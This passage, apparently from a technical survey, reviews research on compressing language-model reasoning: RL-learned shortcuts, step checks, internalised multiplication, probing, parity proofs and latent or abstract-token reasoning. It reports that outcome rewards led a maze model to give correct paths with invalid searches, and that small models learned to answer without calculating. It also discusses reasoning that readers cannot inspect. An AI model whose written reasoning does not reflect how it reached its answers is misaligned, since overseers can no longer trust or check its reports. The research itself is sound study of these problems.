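The shortcuts also depended on the chains in the original training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight that made contractions more likely. If three lengthenings and one contraction are available, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a 1 in 4 chance, and a weight of 4 raises this to 4 in 7. A higher weight produces more contractions and more runs of consecutive contractions.

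With a low weight, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. To find out whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a control dataset with about as many contractions as the data with a weight of 2, but fewer consecutive ones. The model trained on it behaved much like the one trained with a weight of 1. The model therefore needed to know the individual rules and to have seen them applied one after another, as separate steps, before it learned to merge them.

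Other researchers have found different requirements. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills by combining ones they already have. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve longer chains of subproblems through reinforcement learning only if it had already trained on chains of two. A model that had only learned each skill separately did not improve. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may already have seen similar combinations.

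Reinforcement learning does not always enable a model to solve new problems. In Chaudhry's experiment, the original model could solve 98 of 100 sampled test problems when given 64 attempts at each, and the GRPO models did no better. They had become more reliable at problems the original model could already solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve new problems only when the training problems were slightly too hard for it. The token limit in the rewriting task creates this kind of difficulty, because the model's existing method is correct but too long.

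### Shortcuts for Boolean circuits

A model could memorize the replacement "bae" → "a" without learning anything more general. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values. An exclusive-or gate (⊕) outputs true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ false is A. A primitive step removes one gate, while a macro step can replace A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) with A at once.

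Qwen3-4B's training data may already have included such rules, so Abdulsalam and colleagues replaced the gate names with unfamiliar tokens. They taught the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time, but showed it none of the macros they later tested. They then trained it using GRPO, with a limit of 128 tokens and a reward for the final answer. The variable names changed with every problem, so memorising strings could not help.

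Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits for which the long method fitted within the limit. It rarely solved a circuit that needed a shortcut, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits when the solution had to save one line, 20 when it had to save two, 6 when it had to save three and 4 when it had to save four. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

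The next table shows how often the model correctly applied four simplifications to circuits where they were possible. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and X and Y stand for any part of a circuit.

| Simplification | Required during GRPO training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
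| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The first two results show that the model learned operations it could apply to new variables. The third shows some transfer to an operation that training never required. In all three, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so the model can drop it. The fourth simplification, the absorption law, works for a different reason, and the model never used it. The law is standard in textbooks on the subject, so the model was probably not just recalling algebra it had read.

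The circuit experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can build valid macros in a language model. It compares GRPO only with the model's starting point, so it does not test whether rejection fine-tuning would have built worse macros.

### What the step check revealed

Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every line of the circuit solutions with exact Boolean algebra. At each level of difficulty, every solution with a correct answer also had only valid steps. A check of the answers alone would have accepted the same solutions, but nobody could have known this without checking the steps. In the rewriting task, rewarding the final letter also favoured valid shortcuts, and the evidence comes from classifying the rewrites.

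Spurious rewrites stayed rare under GRPO, which is easier to explain if the target letter was hidden from the model. The paper's main text says that the model is given only the starting word, but the appendix says that it is also given the target letter. With the target, the model could earn the reward every time by writing a single false line, such as "bbimrgdg" → "b". If the target is hidden, the model has to work it out, and following the rules is the most reliable way to do that.

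An outcome reward can also make the steps worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each model wrote out the steps of a standard search algorithm and then gave its path, and a program could check both. GRPO raised one model's share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1% on the kind of maze the model had trained on, but the share of correct paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For another model, trained on a different kind of maze, nearly all correct paths still came with a valid search.

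The difference probably comes from how closely the answer depends on the written steps. In the rewriting task, the answer is the last word of the chain, and each line starts from the line before, so a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In the maze task, the model writes the path after the search and can get the path right even if the search is wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on searches copied from unrelated mazes. After GRPO, it found correct paths in 99.5% of mazes of the kind it had trained on, but none of its searches were valid.

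If a program can check the steps, developers can include the result in the reward. Zhang and colleagues did this for artificial word problems whose correct steps they knew:

R = α × (reward for the answer) + (1 − α) × (share of steps that are correct)

A weight of α = 0.2, which makes the steps count for most of the reward, gave the best balance between correct answers and sound reasoning. Including the steps in the reward reduced structural errors and raised first-attempt accuracy on harder problems by 4% to 5%. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, since Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if its steps were also correct.

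### Why ordinary language is harder

Nobody can list the valid steps of reasoning in English the way Abdulsalam and colleagues could for their grammar. For example, "By symmetry, the other case gives the same result" is a valid macro step in one argument and a mistake in another. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes for a complete check of the steps.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) applies two such measures to a small Qwen model trained on 40 tasks. The first is how much the model's answer changes when its written reasoning is cut short at each point. The second compares GPT-4o-mini's answer from the reasoning alone with its answer when it can also see the question. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer lowered the first measure on 19 tasks and the second on 17.

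Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. This fits the contrast between the rewriting task and the mazes, since rewarding the answer is unlikely to improve steps that the answer doesn't need. Neither measure shows that the steps are valid. Yu and colleagues note that reasoning can score well on the second even if it leaves out necessary steps.

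*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) comes closer to checking each step by using OpenAI's o4-mini to look for errors in probability calculations. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the errors that o4-mini found, but the smallest models often learned to give an answer without doing the calculation. Because o4-mini can miss an error or mark a valid shortcut as an error, its counts are less certain than those from the grammar.

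Another difference is that, before reinforcement learning, the model in the rewriting task was trained only on valid steps, whereas the internet text used to train language models contains many bad arguments. A language model may therefore produce invalid shortcuts more readily from the start, and some of them will lead to correct answers often enough to earn rewards.

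## Multiplication without written steps

A model trained on examples with written steps can learn to multiply large numbers without writing any. Deng and colleagues explain that written steps help the model learn how to reach the answer during training, and afterwards give it a place to record intermediate results. A model that keeps those results in its hidden states may not need to write them down.

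An early attempt copied those hidden states from another model. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), a teacher model writes out its steps, a student learns to answer from the teacher's hidden states, and a third model learns to predict those states from the question alone. The student and the third model can then answer questions without the teacher. With this method, GPT-2 Medium multiplied 96% of pairs of five-digit numbers correctly, compared with 2% after training on answers alone. GPT-2 Small reached 10% with the same method.

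### Removing the steps from the left

The 2024 method, stepwise internalisation, needs no teacher. Take 12 × 34, which a pupil would work out as 12 × 4 = 48 plus 12 × 30 = 360. The model reads and writes every number backwards, starting with the ones digit, because this makes the digits easier to predict. The written steps are therefore "8 4 + 0 6 3", and the answer, 408, is "8 0 4". Training removes the steps one token at a time:

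| Stage | What the model writes before the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 |
| 4 | 6 3 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | nothing |

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives the correct text a high probability. For a question x, steps z₁ to z_m and an answer y, the loss with the first s tokens removed is

loss = −log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

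With s = 0, this is ordinary training on written steps. Once s reaches m, only the answer is left. The number of removed tokens follows a fixed schedule:

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

Here t counts the training updates so far, T is the number of updates in one pass through the data, and the brackets mean rounding down. Δ is the number of tokens to remove per pass, which was 8 for multiplication. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers are 246 tokens long, so removing them all takes about 31 passes.

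Each removal changes the task abruptly, which can ruin training. Deng and colleagues use two remedies. The first, removal smoothing, sometimes removes o extra tokens, where o is a random number with probability proportional to e^(−λo). With their setting of λ = 4, they remove only the scheduled number of tokens 98% of the time and more 2% of the time, so the model has already trained on a few examples of the next stage when that stage begins. The second remedy is to reset the optimiser's running averages after each removal. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the model's parameters, scales each adjustment using running averages of earlier ones, and these are out of date after a removal.

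In tests on seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero at one point even with both remedies, but it recovered. When either remedy was left out, accuracy fell and did not fully recover. Removing 16 tokens per pass also failed, and removing tokens from the right worked much worse than removing them from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect that when the early steps are removed first, the model can spread their work over all the positions of the question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so if they are removed first, the model has only a few positions before the answer in which to do their work.

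Success also depended on the random starting point of training. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in this, and one succeeded while the other failed.

### How well it works

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 117 million parameters) when both numbers have the given number of digits.

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers alone | Writes its steps | Steps internalised |
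|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The internalised model multiplied nine-digit numbers 11 times as fast as the model that wrote out its steps. Training required the written steps, since the model trained without them got none of these products right.

When the numbers reached 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer learn to multiply them without writing out some steps. A version saved partway through training, which still wrote some steps, got more than 70% of the products right and was four times as fast as writing out every step.

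The method did less well on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Mistral 7B scored 51% with its steps internalised, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Phi-3 3.8B scored 31% with its steps internalised, barely above the 28% it reached after training on answers alone and far below the 74% it reached with written steps.

The internalised model gets about one in a hundred nine-digit products wrong. Division would reveal the error, but the model writes no steps that would show where it occurred.

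### What the model computes instead

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a model that had internalised its steps. They used the smallest model for which the method worked, which had two layers with four attention heads each. An attention head gathers information from earlier positions in the text, giving some positions more weight than others. They trained the model on about 81,000 products of four-digit numbers, and it got all 1,000 test problems right. An identical model trained on answers alone got about 1% right, and a larger one with 12 layers did no better.

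They looked for the totals that arise when someone multiplies column by column. Write the digits of the two numbers, from the ones digit up, as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The running total for column k is

ĉ_k = (sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of ĉ_k is the answer digit, and the rest is the carry. For 12 × 34, this gives:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running total | Answer digit | Carry out |
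|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The middle columns are the hardest because they have the most digit products, and their carries depend on all the columns before them. The model trained on answers alone learned the first three answer digits and the last one, but never the four in between.

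Bai and colleagues first replaced single digits in the question and measured how each model's scores for each answer digit changed. In the internalised model, the scores for an answer digit changed when they replaced a question digit it should depend on. In the other model, many of these dependencies were missing between early question digits and middle answer digits.

They then trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a chosen quantity from the hidden states. The probe was linear, so it could only multiply each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and add the results. It predicted the running totals much more accurately from the internalised model's hidden states than from the other model's.

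The attention heads suggest how the model arrives at these totals. Each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each number and stores the result at the current position in the question, before the model begins to answer. When the model later computes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs. For the hundreds digit, these pairs are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with the ones that determine the carry.

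Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each digit, instead of multiplying the digits directly. Every pair of digits therefore gives a different point in space, which later parts of the network can turn into a contribution to the total.

The written steps in training gave the product for each row (48 and 360 for 12 × 34) and the running sum of the rows, but never the column totals. The model therefore seems to have reorganised the calculation instead of carrying out the deleted steps silently. The probe tested only for column totals, so the model may also compute the row products.

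In a final experiment, Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer model without any written steps. They used a linear probe to predict the running total from two heads in the model's second layer, and added the probe's error to the usual loss as an auxiliary loss. This model reached 99% accuracy, so the ordinary model had been large enough for the task but had lacked a training signal that led it to the column totals. The new model's attention formed similar pairs, but one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once, so its method was probably not quite the same.

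### What a probe can prove

A probe shows that information is present in a form it can read, but a powerful probe may be computing the answer itself. If the hidden states contained only the digits of 12 and 34, for example, a powerful probe could multiply the numbers and output 408. A linear probe can't multiply two digits stored separately, but it can approximate their product because larger digits tend to have larger products. Comparing two models helps control for this, because the same approximation was available in the model that failed, and the probe did worse there.

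A probe can read a quantity perfectly even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the quantity inside the model. Suppose they could raise the running total for the tens column of 12 × 34 from 10 to 20. The tens digit should stay 0, but the carry should rise from 1 to 2, changing the answer from 408 to 508. If the model still wrote 408, it would be getting its carry from somewhere else.

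Bai and colleagues changed the digits in the question but did not directly change the totals inside the model. Their evidence makes it likely that the model works with column totals, especially because the attention heads fetch the right pairs and the auxiliary loss fixed the failure. It does not show that a particular stored total produces a particular digit, and they describe their analysis as partial.

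Other studies of hidden reasoning also test either whether information is present in a model's hidden states or whether the model uses it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work in which placeholders replaced the written steps and a probe could still recover the missing steps from a model's deeper layers, which shows that the steps were present. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tests for use by altering individual hidden states and measuring the effect on the text the model writes next.

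### Steps in one model, a shortcut in another

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, did intervene on hidden states, and found that the same kind of model can reason step by step or take a shortcut, depending on its training data. Their problems are short chains of additions and subtractions, such as

a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, c = ?

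All arithmetic is modulo 23, as in the experiments of Matsutani and colleagues. A 12-layer GPT-2 model was trained from scratch on problems of one to five steps and had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps. The test set excluded problems whose earlier steps matched a training problem, so the model could not recall an intermediate result from training.

In one version, the equations always came in the order of the calculation. The model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although its training had included no problems that long.

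To see how, Lin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on the original problem and on an altered one, for example with a = 6 + 4. Then they ran the original again, but replaced the activity in one small part of the network with the activity from the altered run. The patching effect is the share of the correct answer's score that this removes:

PE = (original score − patched score) / original score

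The parts with a large effect on the answer lay along a diagonal, with the model handling each later equation in deeper layers, as one would expect if each step depends on the one before.

They also checked what information these parts carry. Changing the problem a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 alters the numbers but leaves d at 15. From the third step onward, patches from such a problem had little effect, while patches from a problem with a different d had a large effect. The later steps therefore depended on the value of d, not on the numbers used to compute it. This is causal evidence that a model can do successive steps in its hidden states.

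In the other version, the equations came in random order during training. The model still solved every two-step problem, but only about 40% of five-step problems, even when the test equations were in order. The table shows how its accuracy on in-order problems varied with the number of equations that subtract a variable, such as b = 3 − a.

| Equations that subtract a variable | Three-step problems | Five-step problems |
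|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 5% |
| 4 | – | 3% |

A shortcut explains this. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, a model can collect the numbers with their signs, in any order, and compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 without working out a or b. If the middle equation is b = 3 − a, the shortcut fails, because the 6 and the 2 now have to be subtracted even though neither has a minus sign. A model that worked out each variable would have no special difficulty with this case, and the model trained on ordered equations had hardly any.

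Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in four large models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They told the models to answer three-step problems without writing any reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable to about 30% when two did. It did better on nine-step problems with no such equations than on three-step problems with two. This evidence comes only from the models' answers, so a shortcut is a likely explanation but was not observed directly. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, these models had not gone through anything like stepwise internalisation.

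The two versions differ in how much the model has to track. With ordered equations, each variable comes from the equation just before, so the model never has to search for it. Multiplication is similarly regular because Deng and colleagues used numbers of a fixed length. The digits a₁ and b₂ always stood in the same places, and an attention head could learn those positions. Word problems vary in layout and in the order of their facts, which may be one reason why accuracy fell so much on GSM8K after internalisation. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) notes that, in earlier work, learning hidden multi-step reasoning had required demanding conditions, including training on examples that combine facts in the same way as the test.

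### Right on familiar inputs, wrong on unusual ones

Removing steps can also make a model less reliable in ways that an ordinary test will miss. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) counts a procedure as internalised only if the fast model gives the same answer as the slow procedure on every possible input.

The main task is to add up 15 to 25 numbers modulo n, writing the total after each one. Starting from 0 with n = 7, the inputs 5, 4 and 6 give totals of 5, 2 and 1. Transformers with four layers learned this easily from written totals but not from final answers alone. When the researchers removed the written totals, starting from the left, training either succeeded or left the model near chance accuracy. Successful models were often almost perfect on new inputs from the training distribution. But many of them failed on inputs from a different distribution,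 with sums biased towards certain values, and accuracy fell further as the researchers removed more of the totals. Models that wrote their totals showed little or no such drop.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested whether each deleted step moves into its own layer, as is commonly assumed. For the same number of parameters, wide models internalised the task more often than deep ones, and some single-layer models succeeded. These results contradict the assumption, under which a model would need about as many layers as steps, and extra layers would help more than extra width. Because a transformer processes all the inputs in parallel, it can combine many of them at once instead of passing a total from layer to layer.

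Models had more trouble with n = 11 and n = 13 than with 14, 15 or 16, which supports this view. Addition modulo 14 splits into addition modulo 2 and modulo 7, which a network can do side by side and then combine. Addition modulo 11 or 13 doesn't split this way because both numbers are prime. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that splitting allows a smaller network, and conjecture that this makes the task easier to learn.

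One model was trained on a mix of chains of every length, with a hint stating how long the response should be. It learned to answer directly and could still write out all the totals. As with models trained to skip only some of their steps, a chain it writes on request is a new derivation of the answer.

### Learning parity one level at a time

Theorists study these questions with a simpler task called parity, which is to determine whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is closely related to multiplication because each digit of a binary product is the parity of the sum of a column of digit products and a carry.

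*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the task in which only k of the n input bits count, and the learner isn't told which. With n = 30 and k = 16, there are about 145 million possible sets. A learner that has found all but one of the right bits still gets only half of its answers right, so training by small improvements gets no signal from a nearly correct guess. For large n, no such method can do much better than guessing if it is trained on answers alone with a manageable number of examples.

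Written steps break the search into small pieces. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity is the product of the k bits. For k = 8, suppose the secret bits are

+1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1

The written steps multiply them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament:

1. Four products of neighbouring bits: −1, +1, +1, −1
2. Two products of those: −1, −1
3. The answer: +1

To learn one of the first four products, the model has to find only two bits. Among 30 bits there are just 435 pairs.

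Huang and colleagues then remove the steps one whole level at a time. In stage 1, the model receives all the steps, and its first layer learns to compute the four products at the bottom. In stage 2, zeros replace those four products, so the second layer has to use the first layer's output. In stage 3, zeros also replace the next two products, and the third layer produces the answer. Each level has half as many products as the one below it, so eight bits take three stages and three layers, and k bits take log₂ k of each. Removing one token at a time would take k − 1 stages, or seven for eight bits.

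Each layer multiplies two bits, each 1 or −1, by averaging them and then applying a fixed function φ, with φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1. Equal bits average to 1 or −1, which φ maps to 1, while different bits average to 0, which φ maps to −1. Because φ is fixed, attention only has to learn which two positions to average.

According to the theorem, for sufficiently long inputs, this training finds the secret bits with very high probability, using a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n. A four-layer model trained on 16 secret bits out of 30 reached 100% accuracy on test inputs. Its attention settled on the two correct positions at each level, so the model still computes the deleted steps internally, one level per layer.

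However, much of this result is built into the design. The researchers fixed φ, restricted each position to lower levels of the tree, and set in advance which layer handles which level. They trained only the attention weights and rounded them to whole numbers after each update. The zeros also stay in the text, where they give the model blank positions to work in.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a single-layer model, but its hidden computation is different. The written steps give the parity of the first secret bit, the first two, the first three and so on, and training removes them one at a time from the left. The finished model takes a weighted sum of the input bits and applies a fixed function that gives 1 for odd sums and 0 for even ones. With eight secret bits, it could count five 1s and answer "odd" without working out any of the partial parities. So whether a model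 still computes the deleted steps internally can depend on its design, even though both models answer correctly.

### Why long inputs may still need written steps

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. Their transformers need a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to N to find either the parity of N bits or the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers. The theorems apply to transformers with hard attention, in which each head takes information from only one position, and whose number of layers and heads stays fixed as the inputs get longer.

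The proof fixes a few input bits to control where the attention heads attend. A hard-attention head attends to the position with the highest score, and a careful choice of bits can keep that position the same whatever the remaining bits are. The heads attend to the input again for each token the model writes, so each token requires fixing a few more bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the bits are still free once every head has a fixed target. Changing one of these free bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some inputs.

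Amiri and colleagues expect stepwise internalisation to run into such limits. In their experiments, ordinary transformers computing parity could skip about two of every three written steps and still succeed, but larger gaps caused failures. They also show that a chain of about N log N steps is enough for a full multiplication.

The theorems agree with each other because they make different assumptions:

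| Work | Layers | What a head can take in | Written steps for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | log₂ k, so more for longer problems | an average over several positions | none, but with blank positions |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | one | a weighted sum over all positions | none |
| Amiri and colleagues | a fixed number | one position | at least in proportion to N |

The lower bound concerns models of fixed depth, but the model of Huang and colleagues gains a layer each time the number of secret bits doubles. Amiri and colleagues name logarithmic depth as a possible way around their result. Adding blank positions alone wouldn't be enough, since they prove that a hard-attention transformer of fixed depth would need a number of them that grows faster than any polynomial in N to compute parity. The lower bound doesn't cover the one-layer model either, because a head that adds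 up all the bits at once can't be made to ignore any of them.

The theorems also address different questions. Huang and colleagues and Tsilivis and colleagues ask whether training can find a solution when the relevant bits are secret, while Amiri and colleagues ask whether a solution exists at all within a given design when every bit is relevant. A model may need written steps only while learning a task, or every time it does the task.

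None of this conflicts with 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers. The lower bound describes how the required number of written steps grows as inputs get longer. It doesn't rule out that a fixed model, if big enough, could handle any particular input size without written steps. The proof also doesn't cover ordinary transformers such as GPT-2, because they use soft attention, which can draw on many positions at once. And the model that multiplies nine-digit numbers writes up to 18 answer digits one after another, and can attend to the digits it has already written. Amiri and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that these digits don't help enough to get around the bound.

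The failure at 11 digits is consistent with GPT-2 Small having reached such a limit. It doesn't prove this, because one of the two nine-digit training runs also failed, even though the other showed that the same model could do the task.

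## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model that has internalised its steps goes straight from the question to the answer. Other methods keep the intermediate reasoning but represent it as vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of text.

To write a token, a model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and uses that token's embedding as the next input. Picking a single token discards most of the information in the hidden state. To produce a latent thought, the model skips this step and uses the whole hidden state as its next input. In GPT-2 Small, this replaces one token with a list of 768 numbers.

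### Replacing steps with latent thoughts

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method of this kind called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They borrowed the gradual removal of steps from Deng and colleagues, but put latent thoughts where the steps had been. With one thought per step, training on 17 × 24 would go as follows:

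| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 |
| 1 | thought, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 |
| 2 | thought, thought, 340 + 68 = 408 |
| 3 | thought, thought, thought |

The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so the first thought doesn't have to represent 340. It can be any vector that helps the model predict the later text.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K word problems and on ProsQA, a logic task they designed. Each ProsQA problem is a set of statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model must find which category a named individual belongs to. Many chains of statements do not lead to the answer. The finished models used six latent thoughts on both tasks. The table compares Coconut with several alternatives. A pause token is a fixed token that gives the model an extra position to compute in but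 does not carry over anything from the previous position.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers alone | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On the word problems, Coconut achieved two thirds of the gain from written steps with a third of the tokens (8.2 instead of 25). On ProsQA, it did far better than written steps.

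Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by saying that the model searches through possible paths. In one problem, they made the model switch to words after its first thought, and it gave the category "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. When it switched after the second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They conclude that a thought can represent several possible paths at once, as in a breadth-first search. A model that writes its steps has to name the first link before it has worked out where that link leads. On ProsQA, such a model often ended in the wrong place or invented a link.

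The gain on ProsQA seems to come from the staged training and not from the latent thoughts. In the last rows of the table, models that went through the same stages did almost as well with pause tokens, or with nothing, as with latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the latent reasoning short and found that models almost always gave the same ProsQA answer with no thoughts as with six. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a model with pause tokens, and the pattern reversed when they kept the thoughts but mixed up the training stages.

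In word problems, by contrast, later calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of thoughts per step from zero to one and then two.

### Tying the vectors to a written chain

Coconut does not specify what a thought should contain, but in *Compressed Chain of Thought*, Cheng and Van Durme (2024) train a model to reproduce hidden states from a written chain. They run Llama 2 7B on a question and its written solution, record the hidden states, and select 5% or 10% of them. They then train one copy of the model to generate the selected states from the question alone, and another to answer from those states.

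With 10% of the states, the model solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems, averaging 0.78 seconds per problem. It solved 8.9% with no reasoning, averaging 0.33 seconds, and 31.5% with the full written chain, averaging 8.10 seconds. Adding pause tokens instead of reasoning raised accuracy only to 9.9%. When the answering model received the true hidden states instead of generated ones, it did as well as with the full chain, so the selected states held enough information and the lower accuracy came from errors in predicting them.

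Cheng and Van Durme suggest that someone could later decode such vectors back into the written reasoning, but they did not try it. Decoding them might be difficult because the selected states mostly belonged to punctuation and articles. A model can store a result at a comma, so the token at that position doesn't reveal what the state contains.

CODI, another method from this period, trains a teacher that writes its steps and a student that uses latent thoughts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the student as learning to give the correct answer and to match the teacher's hidden states at certain points. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on GSM8K with GPT-2 Small, CODI scored 42.2% and written steps scored 41.6%. With Llama 3.2 1B, CODI scored 56.0% and written steps scored 59.4%. CODI used less than half as many tokens as written steps.

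Coconut and CODI use a fixed number of thoughts. CoLaR, which Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, lets the user choose how much text each thought should cover. It merges the embeddings of c neighbouring tokens into one vector:

merged embedding = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_c) / √c

Dividing the sum by √c keeps the merged embedding at the size of a normal one, whereas an ordinary average, which divides by c, would make it smaller because the vectors are unrelated. During training, c varies at random. The model learns to predict a range of likely values for the next merged embedding. Sampling from that range produces different reasoning paths for the same problem, which reinforcement learning requires.

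Compared with written steps, CoLaR shortened Llama 3.2 1B's reasoning by 53.3% on four sets of school problems and lowered its accuracy by 4.8%. CoLaR was 14.1% more accurate than earlier latent methods at similar compression, although Tan and colleagues had to rebuild CODI, one of those methods, for the comparison. On the harder MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by up to 5.4% and shortened the latent chains by 82.8%.

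A merged embedding alone isn't enough to reliably recover the original token sequence, because a sum doesn't record the order of its terms. The tokens of "5 − 3" and "3 − 5" merge into the same vector, so a decoder would have to work out the order from the context.

### Abstract tokens

Reasoning written in discrete tokens can also be unreadable. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens with no assigned meaning to a model's vocabulary. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before it responds. A trace might begin "C, AE, F, A, BB".

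Ramji and colleagues give the tokens a use by placing them between a written reasoning chain and the answer. The model can use the chain when it produces the abstract tokens, but it can use only the question and the abstract tokens when it produces the answer, so anything useful in the chain has to pass through those tokens. They then train the model to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this training, they use reinforcement learning to reward token sequences that lead to good responses. The table compares Qwen3-8B trained this way with the same model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on written reasoning.

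| Test | Written reasoning | Tokens | Abstract tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

This comes much closer to written reasoning than Coconut did, on a larger model and harder problems. But in the same experiments, stepwise internalisation, the method of Deng and colleagues, reached 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, and fine-tuning on answers without reasoning reached 85.8%. The token counts include the response as well as the reasoning. On AIME, the model wrote over 3,000 tokens although its abstract trace was limited to 128, so most of them must have been ordinary text.

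An abstract token looks like a supertoken but has no expansion, because no dictionary exists for "AE". The order of the tokens matters, since shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%. This suggests that the sequence carries information, but the drop could also occur because the model handles an unfamiliar order poorly.

### Merging latent steps

Developers can shorten latent reasoning further by merging several hidden steps into one. Shankar (2026), in *Learning Shortcut Models for Efficient Recursive Reasoning*, did this with a 7-million-parameter model that solves visual puzzles by repeatedly updating its hidden state. Shankar trained a second model to jump ahead h updates in one step, and to reach the same state with one jump of 2h as with two jumps of h.

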